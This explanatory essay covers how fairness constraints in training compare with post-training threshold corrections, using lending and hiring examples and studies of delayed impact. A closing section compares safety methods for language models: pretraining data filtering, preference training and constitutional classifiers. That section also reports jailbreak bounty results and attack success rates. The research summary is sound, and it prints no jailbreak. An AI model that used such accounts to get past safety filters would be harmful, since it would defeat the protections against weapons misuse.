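Blum and Stangl show how reweighting can fail when both problems occur together. Suppose group B has 800 people, of whom 200 are qualified. The data omit two-thirds of the unqualified people, leaving 200, and mislabel half of the qualified ones. Of the 400 people now in the data, 100 are labelled as qualified. This is 25%, the same as the true rate, so reweighting to match rates changes nothing. But because of the wrong labels, a learner that rejects everyone in B makes 100 errors on the data, the same number as one that chooses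 correctly. Equal opportunity still leads to the right rule if group A is large enough.

A constraint may also help when labels are merely noisy. Cruz and Hardt found that some fairness methods were more accurate than ordinary gradient boosting. As a possible explanation, they cite findings that fairness constraints can help a model learn from noisy labels by improving what it learns about small subpopulations. They also cite work connecting the constraints with methods for coping with data that change between training and use. They didn't test either explanation.

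### Information stripped from a representation

Any method that found the best rule under the constraint would produce the same losses and gains described so far. Constrained training can do further damage by changing what the model computes from each person's file.

A neural network converts a file into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer calculates the score from that list. Some developers try to remove group membership from the representation, so that nothing computed from it can depend on the group. They usually do this with an adversary, as Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell did, but give it the representation instead of the final output.

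Zhao and Gordon's bound then applies to every later use of the representation. Suppose a bank removes sex from its representation to approve loans fairly, and a colleague later uses the same representation to predict something that happens to 70% of women and 20% of men. For any predictor based on the representation alone, the error rate for women and the error rate for men must add up to at least 50%, even if nobody wanted demographic parity for that task. If the bank had adjusted its loan approval thresholds instead, the colleague could have ignored those thresholds.

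Zhao and Gordon tested the method on the Adult census data, using a network with three hidden layers to predict who earned at least $50,000. They report the sum of the two groups' error rates and the difference between them, which together give the rate for each group:

| Strength of the adversary | Gap in share predicted to be high earners | Error, men | Error, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 19.5% | 8.0% |
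| 0.1 | 0.190 | 19.7% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 0.113 | 19.6% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 0.032 | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 0.028 | 23.6% | 12.4% |

At strengths up to 5, the method closed most of the gap, and error rates rose by about half a percentage point for men and one and a half for women. Raising the strength to 50 closed hardly any more of the gap but made predictions about three percentage points worse for both groups.

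Almost all of the damage in that last step came from training rather than from the constraint itself. A developer could have narrowed the gap from 0.032 to 0.028 by changing the predictions for 0.4% of one group, which would have raised that group's error rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. At a strength of 50, the network was less accurate for women than a rule that predicts every woman is a low earner, which would be wrong for 11.3% of them.

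Both groups lost here, whereas levelling down by thresholds hurts one group and leaves the other where it was. This happened because the penalty still applied to any trace of sex in the representation after the predictions had become nearly equal. Much of what predicts income in these data, such as occupation and hours worked, is also related to sex. A strong enough adversary pushes the model to discard this information, even where it helps to distinguish one woman from another.

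Zhao and Gordon prove that equal representations also bring the two groups' error rates closer together if the best rules for the groups are similar and outcomes aren't too noisy. The effect was slight on the Adult data, where the difference in error rates was 11.5 percentage points without the adversary, 10.6 at a strength of 5 and 11.2 at a strength of 50.

A developer can avoid most of this risk by leaving the representation alone. Chai and colleagues do this by training the network normally and then retraining only the last layer. Adjusting thresholds by group also removes nothing from the representation. On the photographs, retraining the last layer left a smaller gap than adjusting thresholds did. Its accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 80.8% for adjusting thresholds, a difference within the variation between runs.

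### Irrelevant proxies

Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova describe another kind of damage, which affects models that must satisfy demographic parity but can't use the applicant's group. In their hiring example, an employer has always hired on work experience alone. Women have less experience on average, so the employer hires fewer of them. Hair length is irrelevant to the job, but women tend to have longer hair.

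An ordinary model trained on these records bases its decisions on experience. A model trained for demographic parity without access to sex learns to favour long hair as well, because that raises the hiring rate for women. This preference also helps long-haired men and harms short-haired women whom the ordinary model would have hired.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary model selects anyone with at least ten years of experience. The constrained model adds a tenth of a person's hair length in centimetres to their years of experience and selects anyone who scores above 12. A woman with ten years of experience and 10 cm of hair scores 11 and is rejected, while a man with nine years and 40 cm scores 13 and is selected. With separate thresholds of eight years for women and eleven for men, she would be selected and he wouldn't, and nobody would be rejected in favour of a less experienced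 person of the same sex.

The training algorithm is working correctly here. According to the result of Zeng and colleagues described earlier, the best rule under demographic parity without group labels sets each applicant's threshold by how likely they are to belong to each group, and hair length is evidence of their sex. A correction made after training would also use hair length if it had to estimate sex from the file. The damage comes from withholding applicants' sex, which developers may do for legal reasons. In that case, complying with the law prevents applicants from being openly treated differently by sex, but some are covertly treated differently because of their hair length.

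### Scores that are no longer probabilities

Training under equalized odds also tends to worsen calibration, because the two conflict when base rates differ. Suppose the lender with the three-value score retrains its model under the constraint, and in both groups the average score becomes 75% for repayers and 52% for defaulters. The average score in A is then 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 52% = 69.3%, although 75% of A repay. In B it is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 52% = 65.8%, although only 60% repay. The average score is therefore almost six points too low in A and almost six points too high in B.

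*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) used COMPAS to compare training under equalized odds, by the method of Zafar and colleagues, with a correction after training that randomly reverses some scores. Both brought the groups' error rates together, but both lost calibration. After a correction, a developer still has the original calibrated score for other uses, whereas constrained training produces only the altered score. Recalibrating that score within each group would bring back the unequal error rates.

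They also asked whether a developer could keep calibration and equalize only the average score of defaulters, or only that of repayers. The only way, if neither group's score can be improved, is to make the better group's score less informative. Their algorithm does this by replacing the scores of randomly chosen people with their group's base rate. To raise the average score of defaulters in B from 46.5% to A's 58.8%, the lender would have to replace the scores of

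(58.8 − 46.5) / (60 − 46.5) = 91%

of applicants in B with a flat 60%. Repayers in B would then average 60.8% instead of 69%, even further below A's 80.4%. The lender can't equalize the averages for repayers at all. Even if it gave everyone in A a score of 75%, repayers there would still be above B's 69%.

COMPAS was a case of the second kind, where no amount of withholding could equalize the error rates. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated scores could equalize them with fewer errors, so constraining the predictor during training has no advantage here. They advise choosing between calibration and equal error rates and, where possible, collecting better data on the group with more errors.

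### Telling moved thresholds from lost information

Cruz and Hardt introduced unprocessing to make models comparable, but a developer can also use it to check whether training has damaged what a model learned.

1. Train an ordinary model and a constrained model on the same data, trying a similar range of settings for each.
2. Unprocess both models on held-out data, giving each group its most accurate threshold.
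3. Compare the two models' accuracy on test data, using those thresholds.

Suppose the ordinary model is 80% accurate and the constrained one 76%. If unprocessing brings the constrained model back to 80%, training had in effect only moved the thresholds, and the constraint accounts for the whole four-point loss. If it reaches only 77%, the other three points were lost because the model's scores are worse. The model may have lost information, or training may have gone badly, so the developer should try other training settings before attributing those three points to the constraint.

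The hiring model fails this test. A woman with nine years of experience and 40 cm of hair scores 13, while a woman with ten years and 10 cm scores 11. Any threshold for women that admits the second also admits the first, so unprocessing can't restore the rule based on experience.

In an appendix, Cruz and Hardt applied the test to the census income data, using the two training methods that had done best, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM. Before unprocessing, the constrained and ordinary models barely overlapped on a plot of accuracy against the gap between groups. Afterwards they formed clearly overlapping clusters, with high accuracy and large gaps. They conclude that the underlying scores are interchangeable, and that a developer can wait until after training to choose how fair the decisions should be.

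The result makes sense for these methods. Exponentiated gradient retrains ordinary models with new weights, which for a good enough learner amounts to moving the thresholds. But not every constrained model recovered, even though the clusters overlap. In another comparison on the same data, Cruz and Hardt picked the constrained model with the best average of accuracy and fairness, and after unprocessing it was still less accurate than the best ordinary model. The dataset is also very large, and neither method tries to remove information from a representation. Learned fair representations, a method that does, achieved small gaps in their main experiment but was much less accurate.

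Equal accuracy after unprocessing shows only that the two models do equally well at one threshold per group, so the constrained model may still have lost information. A lender that may later adopt stricter thresholds should compare the models' whole ROC curves for each group. If a network's representation will be used for other tasks, a better test is to freeze it, add the group label, and train a new last layer for each task. If that layer does worse than one trained on an unconstrained network's representation, the constraint has removed information that the task needs.

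The test also relies on the recorded outcomes. If the employer with the biased managers unprocessed its fair model, the thresholds that best fit the records would again exclude everyone in B. Accuracy on the records would return to 73.8%, and the employer would correctly conclude that the constraint had only moved the thresholds. But going back to the original thresholds would reduce true accuracy from 75% to 68.8%.

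## What constrained decisions do to people over time

The comparisons so far cover only a lending rule's errors at the moment of decision. Loans also affect who qualifies later, because repaying improves a borrower's credit record and defaulting damages it. Liu, Dean and colleagues studied this effect in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). They found that two common fairness constraints, demographic parity and equal opportunity, can each raise the worse-off group's average credit score, leave it unchanged or lower it, even where an unconstrained lender would have raised it.

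### The outcome curve

The model covers one round of lending. A person's chance of repaying, ρ(x), depends only on their score, x. Repaying adds c₊ points to the score and defaulting takes away c₋, so on average a loan changes it by

Δ(x) = c₊ × ρ(x) − c₋ × (1 − ρ(x))

People who don't get a loan keep the same score, so the change in a group's average score is the sum, over all scores x, of Δ(x) times the share of the group that has score x and gets a loan.

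Suppose the worse-off group, B, has 100 applicants. Of these, 20 repay with probability 0.9, 30 with probability 0.7 and 50 with probability 0.4. Repaying adds 75 points and defaulting takes away 150. A loan then changes the score by an average of +52.5 points in the first set, +7.5 in the second and −60 in the third. The bank lends to the safest applicants first, so the group's average depends on its selection rate, the share of applicants who get a loan:

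| Selection rate in B | Change in B's average score |
|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 50% | +12.75 |
| 53.75% | +10.5 |
| 71.25% | 0 |
| 80% | −5.25 |
| 100% | −17.25 |

Liu and colleagues call the graph of these values the outcome curve. It rises while the next borrower gains on average, which here requires a more than two-thirds chance of repaying, and then falls.

The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8. Without a constraint, it maximizes profit by lending to 20% of group B. A selection rate causes relative harm if the group does worse than it would at that 20% rate, which happens below 20% and above 53.75%. Between those two rates, the group does better. A selection rate causes active harm if the group's average score falls, which happens above 71.25%.

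Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximizing bank never causes active harm, but they assume that any loan with an expected profit also raises the borrower's expected score. This is often reasonable, because a default costs the bank the money it lent while a repaid loan earns only interest. The assumption fails for a lender that profits from loans that hurt people. If fees cut the bank's loss on a default to 1.5 times its profit on a repaid loan, it would break even on applicants with a 0.6 chance of repaying and lend to some people whose scores would fall on average. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, call these people extractive candidates. The 30 applicants in the example with a 0.7 chance of repaying are investment candidates in their terms, because a loan helps them on average but loses the bank money.

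If the bank lends to all 30 investment candidates, their scores rise by about 7.5 points on average, but about nine of them lose 150 points each while the other 21 or so gain 75.

### When a constraint helps and when it harms

Suppose that in the better-off group, A, 80% of applicants repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.4. Without a constraint, the bank lends to 80% of A. If demographic parity leads the bank to lend to 80% of the worse-off group, B, as well, B's average score falls by 5.25 points.

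The bank may choose a lower shared rate, however, depending on the relative sizes of the groups. If each repaid loan earns one unit of profit, the bank expects to earn 0.5 units on a borrower with a 0.9 chance of repaying, lose 0.5 on one with a 0.7 chance, and lose 2 on one with a 0.4 chance. Raising the shared rate from 50% to 80% adds borrowers with a 0.9 chance in A and borrowers with a 0.4 chance in B, so it increases profit only if A has more than four times as many applicants as B.

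| B's share of applicants | Shared rate under demographic parity | Change in B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 80% | −5.25 |
| 20% to 50% | 50% | +12.75 |
| Over 50% | 20% | +10.5 |

The same constraint harms B in the first row, gives it the best possible result in the second and does not affect it in the third, where only A loses loans. Liu and colleagues prove general versions of the first two results. Small minorities are the most exposed to harm, because a bank can afford bad loans to a few people if that lets it keep lending to many.

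Equal opportunity involves a similar compromise over true positive rates. If B makes up 15% of applicants, the most profitable shared rate is 66%, which the bank reaches by lending to half of B. B's average score then rises by 12.75 points, whereas demographic parity would have lowered it. But if B makes up only 10%, the bank prefers to keep A's true positive rate at 90%. To match that rate in B, it must lend to 85% of the group, and B's average score falls by 8.4 points, which is worse than under demographic parity.

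So neither criterion is always safer. But Liu and colleagues show that equal opportunity helps B whenever demographic parity does, and also in some cases where demographic parity harms B, if three conditions hold. The two groups' scores must have the same distribution apart from a shift, the chance of repaying must rise linearly with the score, and lending to everyone in B who scores above the group's average must help B.

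Equal opportunity can also lead a bank to lend less to the worse-off group than it would with no constraint. Suppose that 30 of 100 applicants in the worse-off group repay with probability 0.9 and the other 70 with probability 0.1. In the better-off group, 40 repay with probability 0.9 and 60 with probability 0.7. An unconstrained bank lends to 30% of the first group and 40% of the second. Its true positive rate is 79% in the worse-off group (27 of 34 repayers) and only 46% in the better-off group (36 of 78), because repayers in the worse-off group are concentrated among its highest-scoring applicants. Unless that group makes up about three-quarters of applicants, the bank loses the least money by equalizing the rates through a cut in lending to that group, from 30% to 17%. The group's average score then rises by 9 points instead of 16. Demographic parity never has this effect on a group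 that starts with the lower selection rate.

### When the scores are too low

The case for a constraint is stronger if the bank underestimates the worse-off group. Suppose that 10 of the 20 safest applicants in B look to the bank like the 30 with a 0.7 chance of repaying. Without a constraint, the bank now lends to only 10% of B, and the group's average rises by 5.25 points instead of 10.5. Any selection rate between 10% and 62.5% would be better for B than the rate the bank would choose without a constraint. When the bank had the right scores, that range was 20% to 53.75%. The underestimate also tends to make a constrained bank lend less to B, so it is less likely to lend past the point of harm.

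An auditor has to measure which way the scores are wrong, since the error may favour the group. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited a fintech lender and found that its risk scores led to relatively favourable interest rates for Black borrowers and slightly unfavourable ones for women. It also estimated that a model using race and gender would lower the approval rate for Black borrowers by more than three percentage points and raise it for women by about 1.5. At this lender, the argument that a constraint corrects for scores that underestimate a group's creditworthiness would support a constraint in favour of women but not Black borrowers.

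### The simulation on credit scores

Liu and colleagues ran their model on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, with Black people as 18% of the population and white people as 82%. They estimated the chance of repaying at each score from the data, separately for each group. As in the example, they assumed that repaying adds 75 points and defaulting takes away 150. They tried two banks, which differed in how much a default cost them. The results for Black people were:

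| Loss on a default ÷ profit on a repaid loan | Bank breaks even at | Profit maximization | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | No active harm | No active harm | Active harm |
| 10 | 91% | No active harm | No active harm | No active harm |

With the first bank, equal opportunity changed the average score of Black people by about as much as profit maximization did, while demographic parity lowered it. The second bank is so cautious that even demographic parity doesn't raise its lending to the level where harm starts. Fairness constraints may therefore do more good with very cautious lenders, which deny more people loans that would have helped them.

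The simulation shows that active harm can occur with realistic score distributions, but it's weak evidence of how often it does. The 75-point gain and 150-point loss are assumptions. The default rates in these data are also higher than those for a typical new loan, so a bank could probably lend to more people than in the simulation before it did harm.

### Maximizing the improvement directly

If the aim is to help the worse-off group, the bank could pursue that aim instead of equal rates. Liu and colleagues propose maximizing the group's average improvement while limiting how much profit the bank gives up:

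maximize the change in B's average score, subject to lost profit < δ

The solution is again a threshold. The bank lowers B's threshold until it reaches the peak of the outcome curve or runs out of budget. In the example, reaching the peak means making 30 loans that lose an expected 0.5 units each, for a total of 15 units, which is more than the 10 that the bank earns from B. If the bank will give up only 6 units, it can make 12 of those loans, and B's average rises by 11.4 points instead of 10.5. The solution doesn't depend on how the bank treats A, so the bank has no reason to treat A worse.

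The weakness of this approach is that the bank has to know how a loan affects borrowers. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 200 points instead of 150, a borrower with a 0.7 chance of repaying would lose 7.5 points on average. The peak would then be at 20%, and all 30 extra loans would do harm. A bank can calculate approval rates from its own records, but it has to follow borrowers for some time to learn Δ(x). The score is also only a rough measure of a borrower's welfare.

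### What this means for the choice of route

In the model, putting the constraint into training as a penalty does not in itself avoid this harm. Liu and colleagues prove that maximizing profit minus a penalty on the gap also produces a threshold for each group. As the penalty grows, the thresholds move from the unconstrained ones to those of the exact constraint.

How strong the constraint is matters a great deal, though. Suppose B makes up 15% of applicants and the bank maximizes

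profit per applicant − λ × gap in selection rates

With λ below 0.075, the bank lends to 20% of B, as it would without a penalty. Between 0.075 and 0.3, it lends to 50%, which is best for B. Above 0.3, it lends to 80% and B's average score falls. A bank that adjusts thresholds after training gets the same results by allowing a gap in lending rates of 60, 30 or zero percentage points. The harm comes from the criterion and how strictly the bank applies it, whether during training or afterwards.

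The model gives both routes the same score, so it can't show what happens if training damages the score. But Liu and colleagues prove that, at any selection rate, lending to the highest scorers first maximizes both profit and average improvement. Anything that scrambles the ranking, including a correction, is therefore bad for borrowers as well as the bank. Suppose the bank has only a yes/no classifier that approves the 20 safest applicants in B, and the bank raises the selection rate to 50% by approving 30 of the other 80 at random. Most of those 30 will be people with a 0.4 chance of repaying. B's average then rises by only 0.1 points, compared with 12.75 if the bank had used the scores.

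Thresholds are easier to revise than constrained models. A bank that finds it has lent too freely can raise B's threshold, whereas with constrained training it would have to train a new model. But the bank has to wait for outcomes first, which took 18 to 24 months in the 2003 data. If it spends that time adjusting B's threshold to keep selection rates equal while B's scores are falling, it has to keep lowering the threshold, and the harm can compound.

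The bank also sees only some of the outcomes. If it lends too much, it sees the new borrowers default, but if it lends too little, it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. Retraining doesn't solve this, because the new data have the same gap. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) found in a simulated lending market that some fairness-aware learning algorithms behaved like an ordinary one and failed to address unfairness in the whole population. Its own method, which tries to account for the missing outcomes, was as fair as a baseline given all the outcomes. A simpler remedy is to lend to some applicants just below the threshold and see whether they repay, though the bank then has to accept some extra defaults.

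### When lending more pays the bank back

Liu and colleagues study the effect on borrowers, but the bank's future customers change as well. A borrower who repays a slightly unprofitable loan may be a profitable customer next time. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, use this to show that a fairer policy can turn out better for both sides. They consider policies that minimize

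(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

where λ is now the weight on fairness, between 0 and 1. The solutions are again thresholds for each group. On past data, a higher weight never reduces the lender's loss. Valdrighi and colleagues then let the decisions change people's scores and apply each policy again to the population it has produced.

The bank in the example expects to break even on an applicant in the worse-off group with exactly a 0.8 chance of repaying. If repaying raises that chance to 0.85, the bank expects to gain 5 × 0.85 − 4 = 0.25 units from a second loan. The applicant has an 80% chance of repaying the first loan, so making it adds an expected 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 units in the next round. If the applicant defaults, the bank refuses the second loan and loses nothing more. An applicant just below 0.8 is therefore also worth accepting.

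The theorem generalizes this example. It measures unfairness by the worst-off group's loss, such as its rejection rate, so giving fairness more weight never lowers any group's selection rate. If accepting applicants at the break-even point leaves them costing the lender less than rejecting them would, then giving fairness little or no weight is a mistake, because some fairer policy will be at least as good on both measures in the next round and better on one.

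Valdrighi and colleagues tested this with 500,000 simulated applicants based on the same credit scores. The bank lost five times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, and a default took 150 points off the borrower's score. With no weight on fairness, the threshold for Black applicants was about 655.

| Points gained by repaying | Lowest fairness weight that no fairer policy beats | Threshold for Black applicants at that weight |
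|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

The threshold for white applicants stayed the same. When Valdrighi and colleagues instead measured unfairness by the gap between the groups, the lender also narrowed the gap by turning away white applicants, whose threshold rose from about 600 to 700 at a fairness weight near 0.4. White people made up 88% of applicants, so turning them away lost the lender more than it gained from Black borrowers, and its loss was lowest with no weight on fairness. Levelling down is therefore expensive for the lender in the long run too.

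These results don't contradict those of Liu and colleagues. A small increase in lending near the break-even point can help everyone, while a large one can take the group past the peak of its outcome curve. The comparison may also make the fairer policies look better than they are, for two reasons. It leaves out their first-round cost to the lender, which is tiny for a small change in the threshold but could be large for a threshold 75 or 105 points lower. It also uses rejections to measure how borrowers fare, although getting a loan can leave a borrower worse off. If repaying adds only 37.5 points, a loan raises the expected score only of people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. The bank breaks even at 83%, so few of the extra borrowers could gain.

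Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender that judges its policy by accuracy can mistake harm to applicants for an improvement. In an extreme test, repaying a loan added nothing to a borrower's score, while defaulting still lowered it by 150 points. As the weight on fairness rose, Black applicants became less likely to repay, but the model's accuracy improved because people who had defaulted now had scores so low that the model correctly rejected them. The improvement disappeared when Valdrighi and colleagues counted only the profits and losses on loans made. Anyone who monitors a constrained model should therefore track how people's chances of repaying change, as well as the model's accuracy.

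Jabbari and Wang extend the model of Liu and colleagues to many rounds. They define fairness as a small gap between the groups' average scores after the decisions. In a single round, meeting this condition can cost a lender almost all its profit, even if the groups start out nearly identical. Over many rounds the cost can be close to zero, because the lender loses money on investment candidates only until their scores rise.

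In the running example, the 30 investment candidates lose the bank 15 units in the first round. Suppose that repaying once raises a borrower's chance of repaying from 0.7 to 0.9, and that the bank drops anyone who defaults. The bank earns 10.5 units from the remaining 21 borrowers in the second round and about 9.5 in the third, so it has made an overall profit by the end of the third round.

One of their theorems relies on very strong assumptions. Among everyone the lender might accept, the chance of failure must be at most the initial gap between the groups, as a share of the maximum score, divided by a large constant. With a gap of 10 points out of 100 and a constant of 10, this is 1%. A lender would lose money on these borrowers only if a default cost it at least 99 times what a repaid loan earns. Another theorem avoids this assumption but applies only if the lender gives each person several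 loans before updating their score. In a simulation of a million artificial people over 100 rounds, the investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than a policy that maximized immediate profit, even though the simulation didn't meet all the assumptions of the first theorem. Jabbari and Wang did not run the many-round test on real credit data. A real lender would also have to absorb the early losses and keep the borrower as a customer, since otherwise a competitor gets the profitable second loan.

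### When people respond to the rule

Decisions can also change how people behave before they apply. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* models people who decide whether to meet a requirement, such as becoming creditworthy, by comparing the cost with the reward. Someone makes the effort if

cost ≤ value of a yes × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The difference between the two rates is how much the effort raises the person's chance of approval. Levelling down can shrink this difference, which is another reason to worry about it. In the earlier example with two triangles, the correction cut the difference between group A's two rates from 0.6 to 0.3. If a loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant, becoming creditworthy was worth up to $600 in effort before the correction and up to $300 after it. Some people in A may stop trying, and A's base rate would then fall.

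Under the paper's proposal, the institution first equalizes error rates by randomizing some decisions, then changes how much a favorable decision is worth in each group until the base rates match. In one example, 50% of the first group would comply without any reward, compared with 16% of the second. A larger reward for the second group raises its rate to 50%, and the groups then have both equal error rates and equal predictive values. For a lender, this would mean offering one group better terms for the same decision, which credit law makes very difficult. Keeping the rewards equal across groups sometimes works, but in another example it requires penalizing compliance, and the share who comply falls to 16% in both groups. The model suits taxes or benefit rules, where people can still change what they do, but not decisions based on things that have already happened, such as a criminal record.

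Constraints also affect lenders, and whether they encourage a lender to improve its predictions evidently depends on the criterion it has to meet. Hardt and colleagues argued that equalized odds gives a lender a reason to collect better data. By contrast, *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes research from 2022 that found that requiring equal impact can reduce a firm's incentive to invest in accuracy and can leave everyone worse off, including the protected group.

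In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a lending simulator in which people who keep getting refused gradually stop applying. A lender trained for equal opportunity met the criterion early on. The penalty then faded, and the lender went back to maximizing profit. Between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When Palit and colleagues instead penalized the gap in average wealth, the lender closed the gap, served nearly everyone and kept two-thirds of the maximum profit.

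This supports judging a policy by its outcomes, as Liu and colleagues suggest, but the simulator makes generous lending look safer than it is. Simulated borrowers who default lose no wealth, so a loan can never leave anyone worse off and the outcome curve never turns down. The finding about applications is more useful for a lender that adjusts thresholds. Once people in a group stop applying, the lender gets no new data about them, and its measured gap can look acceptable because the figures leave out the people it discouraged.

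### Field evidence

Most of this evidence comes from theory and simulation. The field studies mainly show who gets credit or how lenders learn, and provide much less evidence about whether a constraint improves borrowers' lives.

*Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022) studied a loan platform whose human evaluators approved women more often than men. The difference didn't shrink over time among applicants as a whole, but it was smaller among repeat applicants. The paper's explanation is that evaluators learned from these applicants' repayments and relied less on beliefs about gender. This fits the idea that information from lending can correct a mistaken belief about a group. But the gap in default rates between men and women was also smaller among repeat borrowers, so part of the change may come from who returned for another loan.

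Other work suggests that credit models trained on men and women together can underestimate women's creditworthiness. According to IPA (2019), a research organization that tests anti-poverty programmes, 93% of women in a study in the Dominican Republic had higher credit scores when men and women had separate models. USAID (2024), the American aid agency, reported that separate models can expand women's access to credit without hurting the performance of the lender's loans. The old scores were too low only if women repaid more often than those scores implied, which higher scores alone don't prove. The finding about loan performance is more reassuring, but it doesn't show how the loans affected borrowers' lives.

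A randomized trial could measure the outcome curve directly by lending to some of the people just below the usual threshold and comparing them over time with similar people who were refused. J-PAL's *The Impact of a Women-Specific Credit Scoring Model on Women's Access* describes a similar trial in the Dominican Republic. The researchers are working with a large bank and a mobile money operator to build a scoring model from women's data alone, using phone records that 19,000 clients authorized. They plan to test whether credit benefits women whom standard models reject. The outcomes include women's work, control over assets, ability to cope with risk and exposure to partner violence, none of which a credit score measures.

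## Safety rules for language models: in training or in a filter

A developer can impose a safety rule on a language model at any stage of training or once the model is in use. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of text. Developers then train it further to answer people's requests well. Once the model is in use, a second model can check users' requests and the first model's answers. To stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, a developer can remove the relevant text before pretraining, train the model to refuse, or leave the model unchanged and filter its answers.

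Filtering a model's answers is post-processing. The other two methods change what the model learns, although fairness researchers would class removing text from the training data as pre-processing because it changes the data.

### Removing text before pretraining

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, so pretraining is the natural stage for keeping knowledge out. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to produce models that knew general biology but not the parts most relevant to weapons.

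1. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the risky topics.
2. A program searched all the training data for those terms. About 92% of documents contained too few of them to need a closer look, and stayed in.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, gave each remaining document a probability of being risky. The program removed those above a threshold.
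4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left.

A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document the word search catches, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. On questions about the risky topics, they did no better than chance when the test hid the alternative answers. O'Brien and colleagues needed that harder format because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test.

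Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a more modest result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The model's margin above guessing on a test of harmful abilities fell by 33%, and its useful abilities were preserved. If guessing scored 25% and the unfiltered model 55%, for example, the filtered model would score 45%, so much of the unwanted knowledge would remain.

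Filtering may work better on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Rathi and Radford that filtering removed more of the unwanted ability as models grew. But their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters and O'Brien and colleagues' had 6.9 billion, both small by current standards. Developers also have to guess which documents to filter out, because research hasn't established which training content leads to which abilities (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

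### Training on preferred answers

Developers usually start safety training by fine-tuning the pretrained model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. These include good answers to ordinary requests and refusals of dangerous ones, and the model learns to imitate them. Graders then compare pairs of answers to the same request. From their choices, a reward model learns to give each answer a number, r, such that

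P(graders prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If graders prefer a refusal to a dangerous answer 95% of the time, the refusal's reward is about 3 points higher. Finally, the developer trains the language model to

maximise average reward − β × distance from the model before this step

The distance measures how far the probabilities of the possible answers have moved, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving them. Some methods do without a separate reward model, but their aim is much the same.

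The exact solution multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that before training, the model gives the dangerous answer 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. After training, it still gives the dangerous answer 31% of the time with β = 1, and 2% of the time with β = 0.5. The figure never reaches zero because the multiplier is always positive, and the procedure doesn't require the model to lose the knowledge behind the answer.

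This solution is also a correction of the original model's outputs. In principle, a developer could get the same result without training by drawing answers from the original model and keeping each with a probability proportional to e^(r/β). But the developer would have to generate and discard a great many answers, which training avoids.

### Checking the text with a second model

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the filters that Anthropic developed. They build one as follows.

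1. They write a constitution, a list in ordinary language of what the filter should allow and what it should block. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, and helping someone obtain restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers of every kind on the list.
3. Other programs translate and reword these examples, and generate attempts to get round the filter. Sharma and colleagues add a large pool of harmless text.
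4. They fine-tune one classifier to score requests and another to score answers.
5. They choose the thresholds that block the most forbidden exchanges while keeping false alarms on harmless conversations below a set limit.

After every token, the answer classifier scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it, without waiting for a check at the end.

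The last step chooses a point on an ROC curve, with "yes" now meaning that the filter blocks the exchange.

### A threshold with an opponent

Like a lender's threshold, a filter works on a finished model and can't supply an answer that the model doesn't have. It can only block the model's answer or replace it. But it reads the whole exchange, whereas the corrections of Hardt and colleagues used only a score and group membership.

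Unlike fairness constraints, safety rules do not equalise anything between groups, and some users work hard to defeat them. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak, and someone who finds one can share it. Loan applicants may also adapt to a lender's rule, but attempts to get past a filter can change so much that its error rate on last month's attempts is a very poor guide to its error rate on next month's.

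Randomising is a bad idea for a language model's safety rules, though a lender may need it to equalise error rates. If a filter let through a random 1% of forbidden answers, someone who asked 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one.

Making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without expertise needs reliable help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues give a simple example in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, and therefore a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. This assumes that the steps are independent, which is wrong if one trick works for every question. Sharma and colleagues therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work for the great majority of questions in a field.

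### What filters cost and what they stop

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They submitted 113 reports, none of which showed a way to get answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical as a product.

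They then took a random tenth of the prompts from this test and tried them on different combinations of safeguards:

| Safeguards | Share of prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and a filter on requests | 2% |
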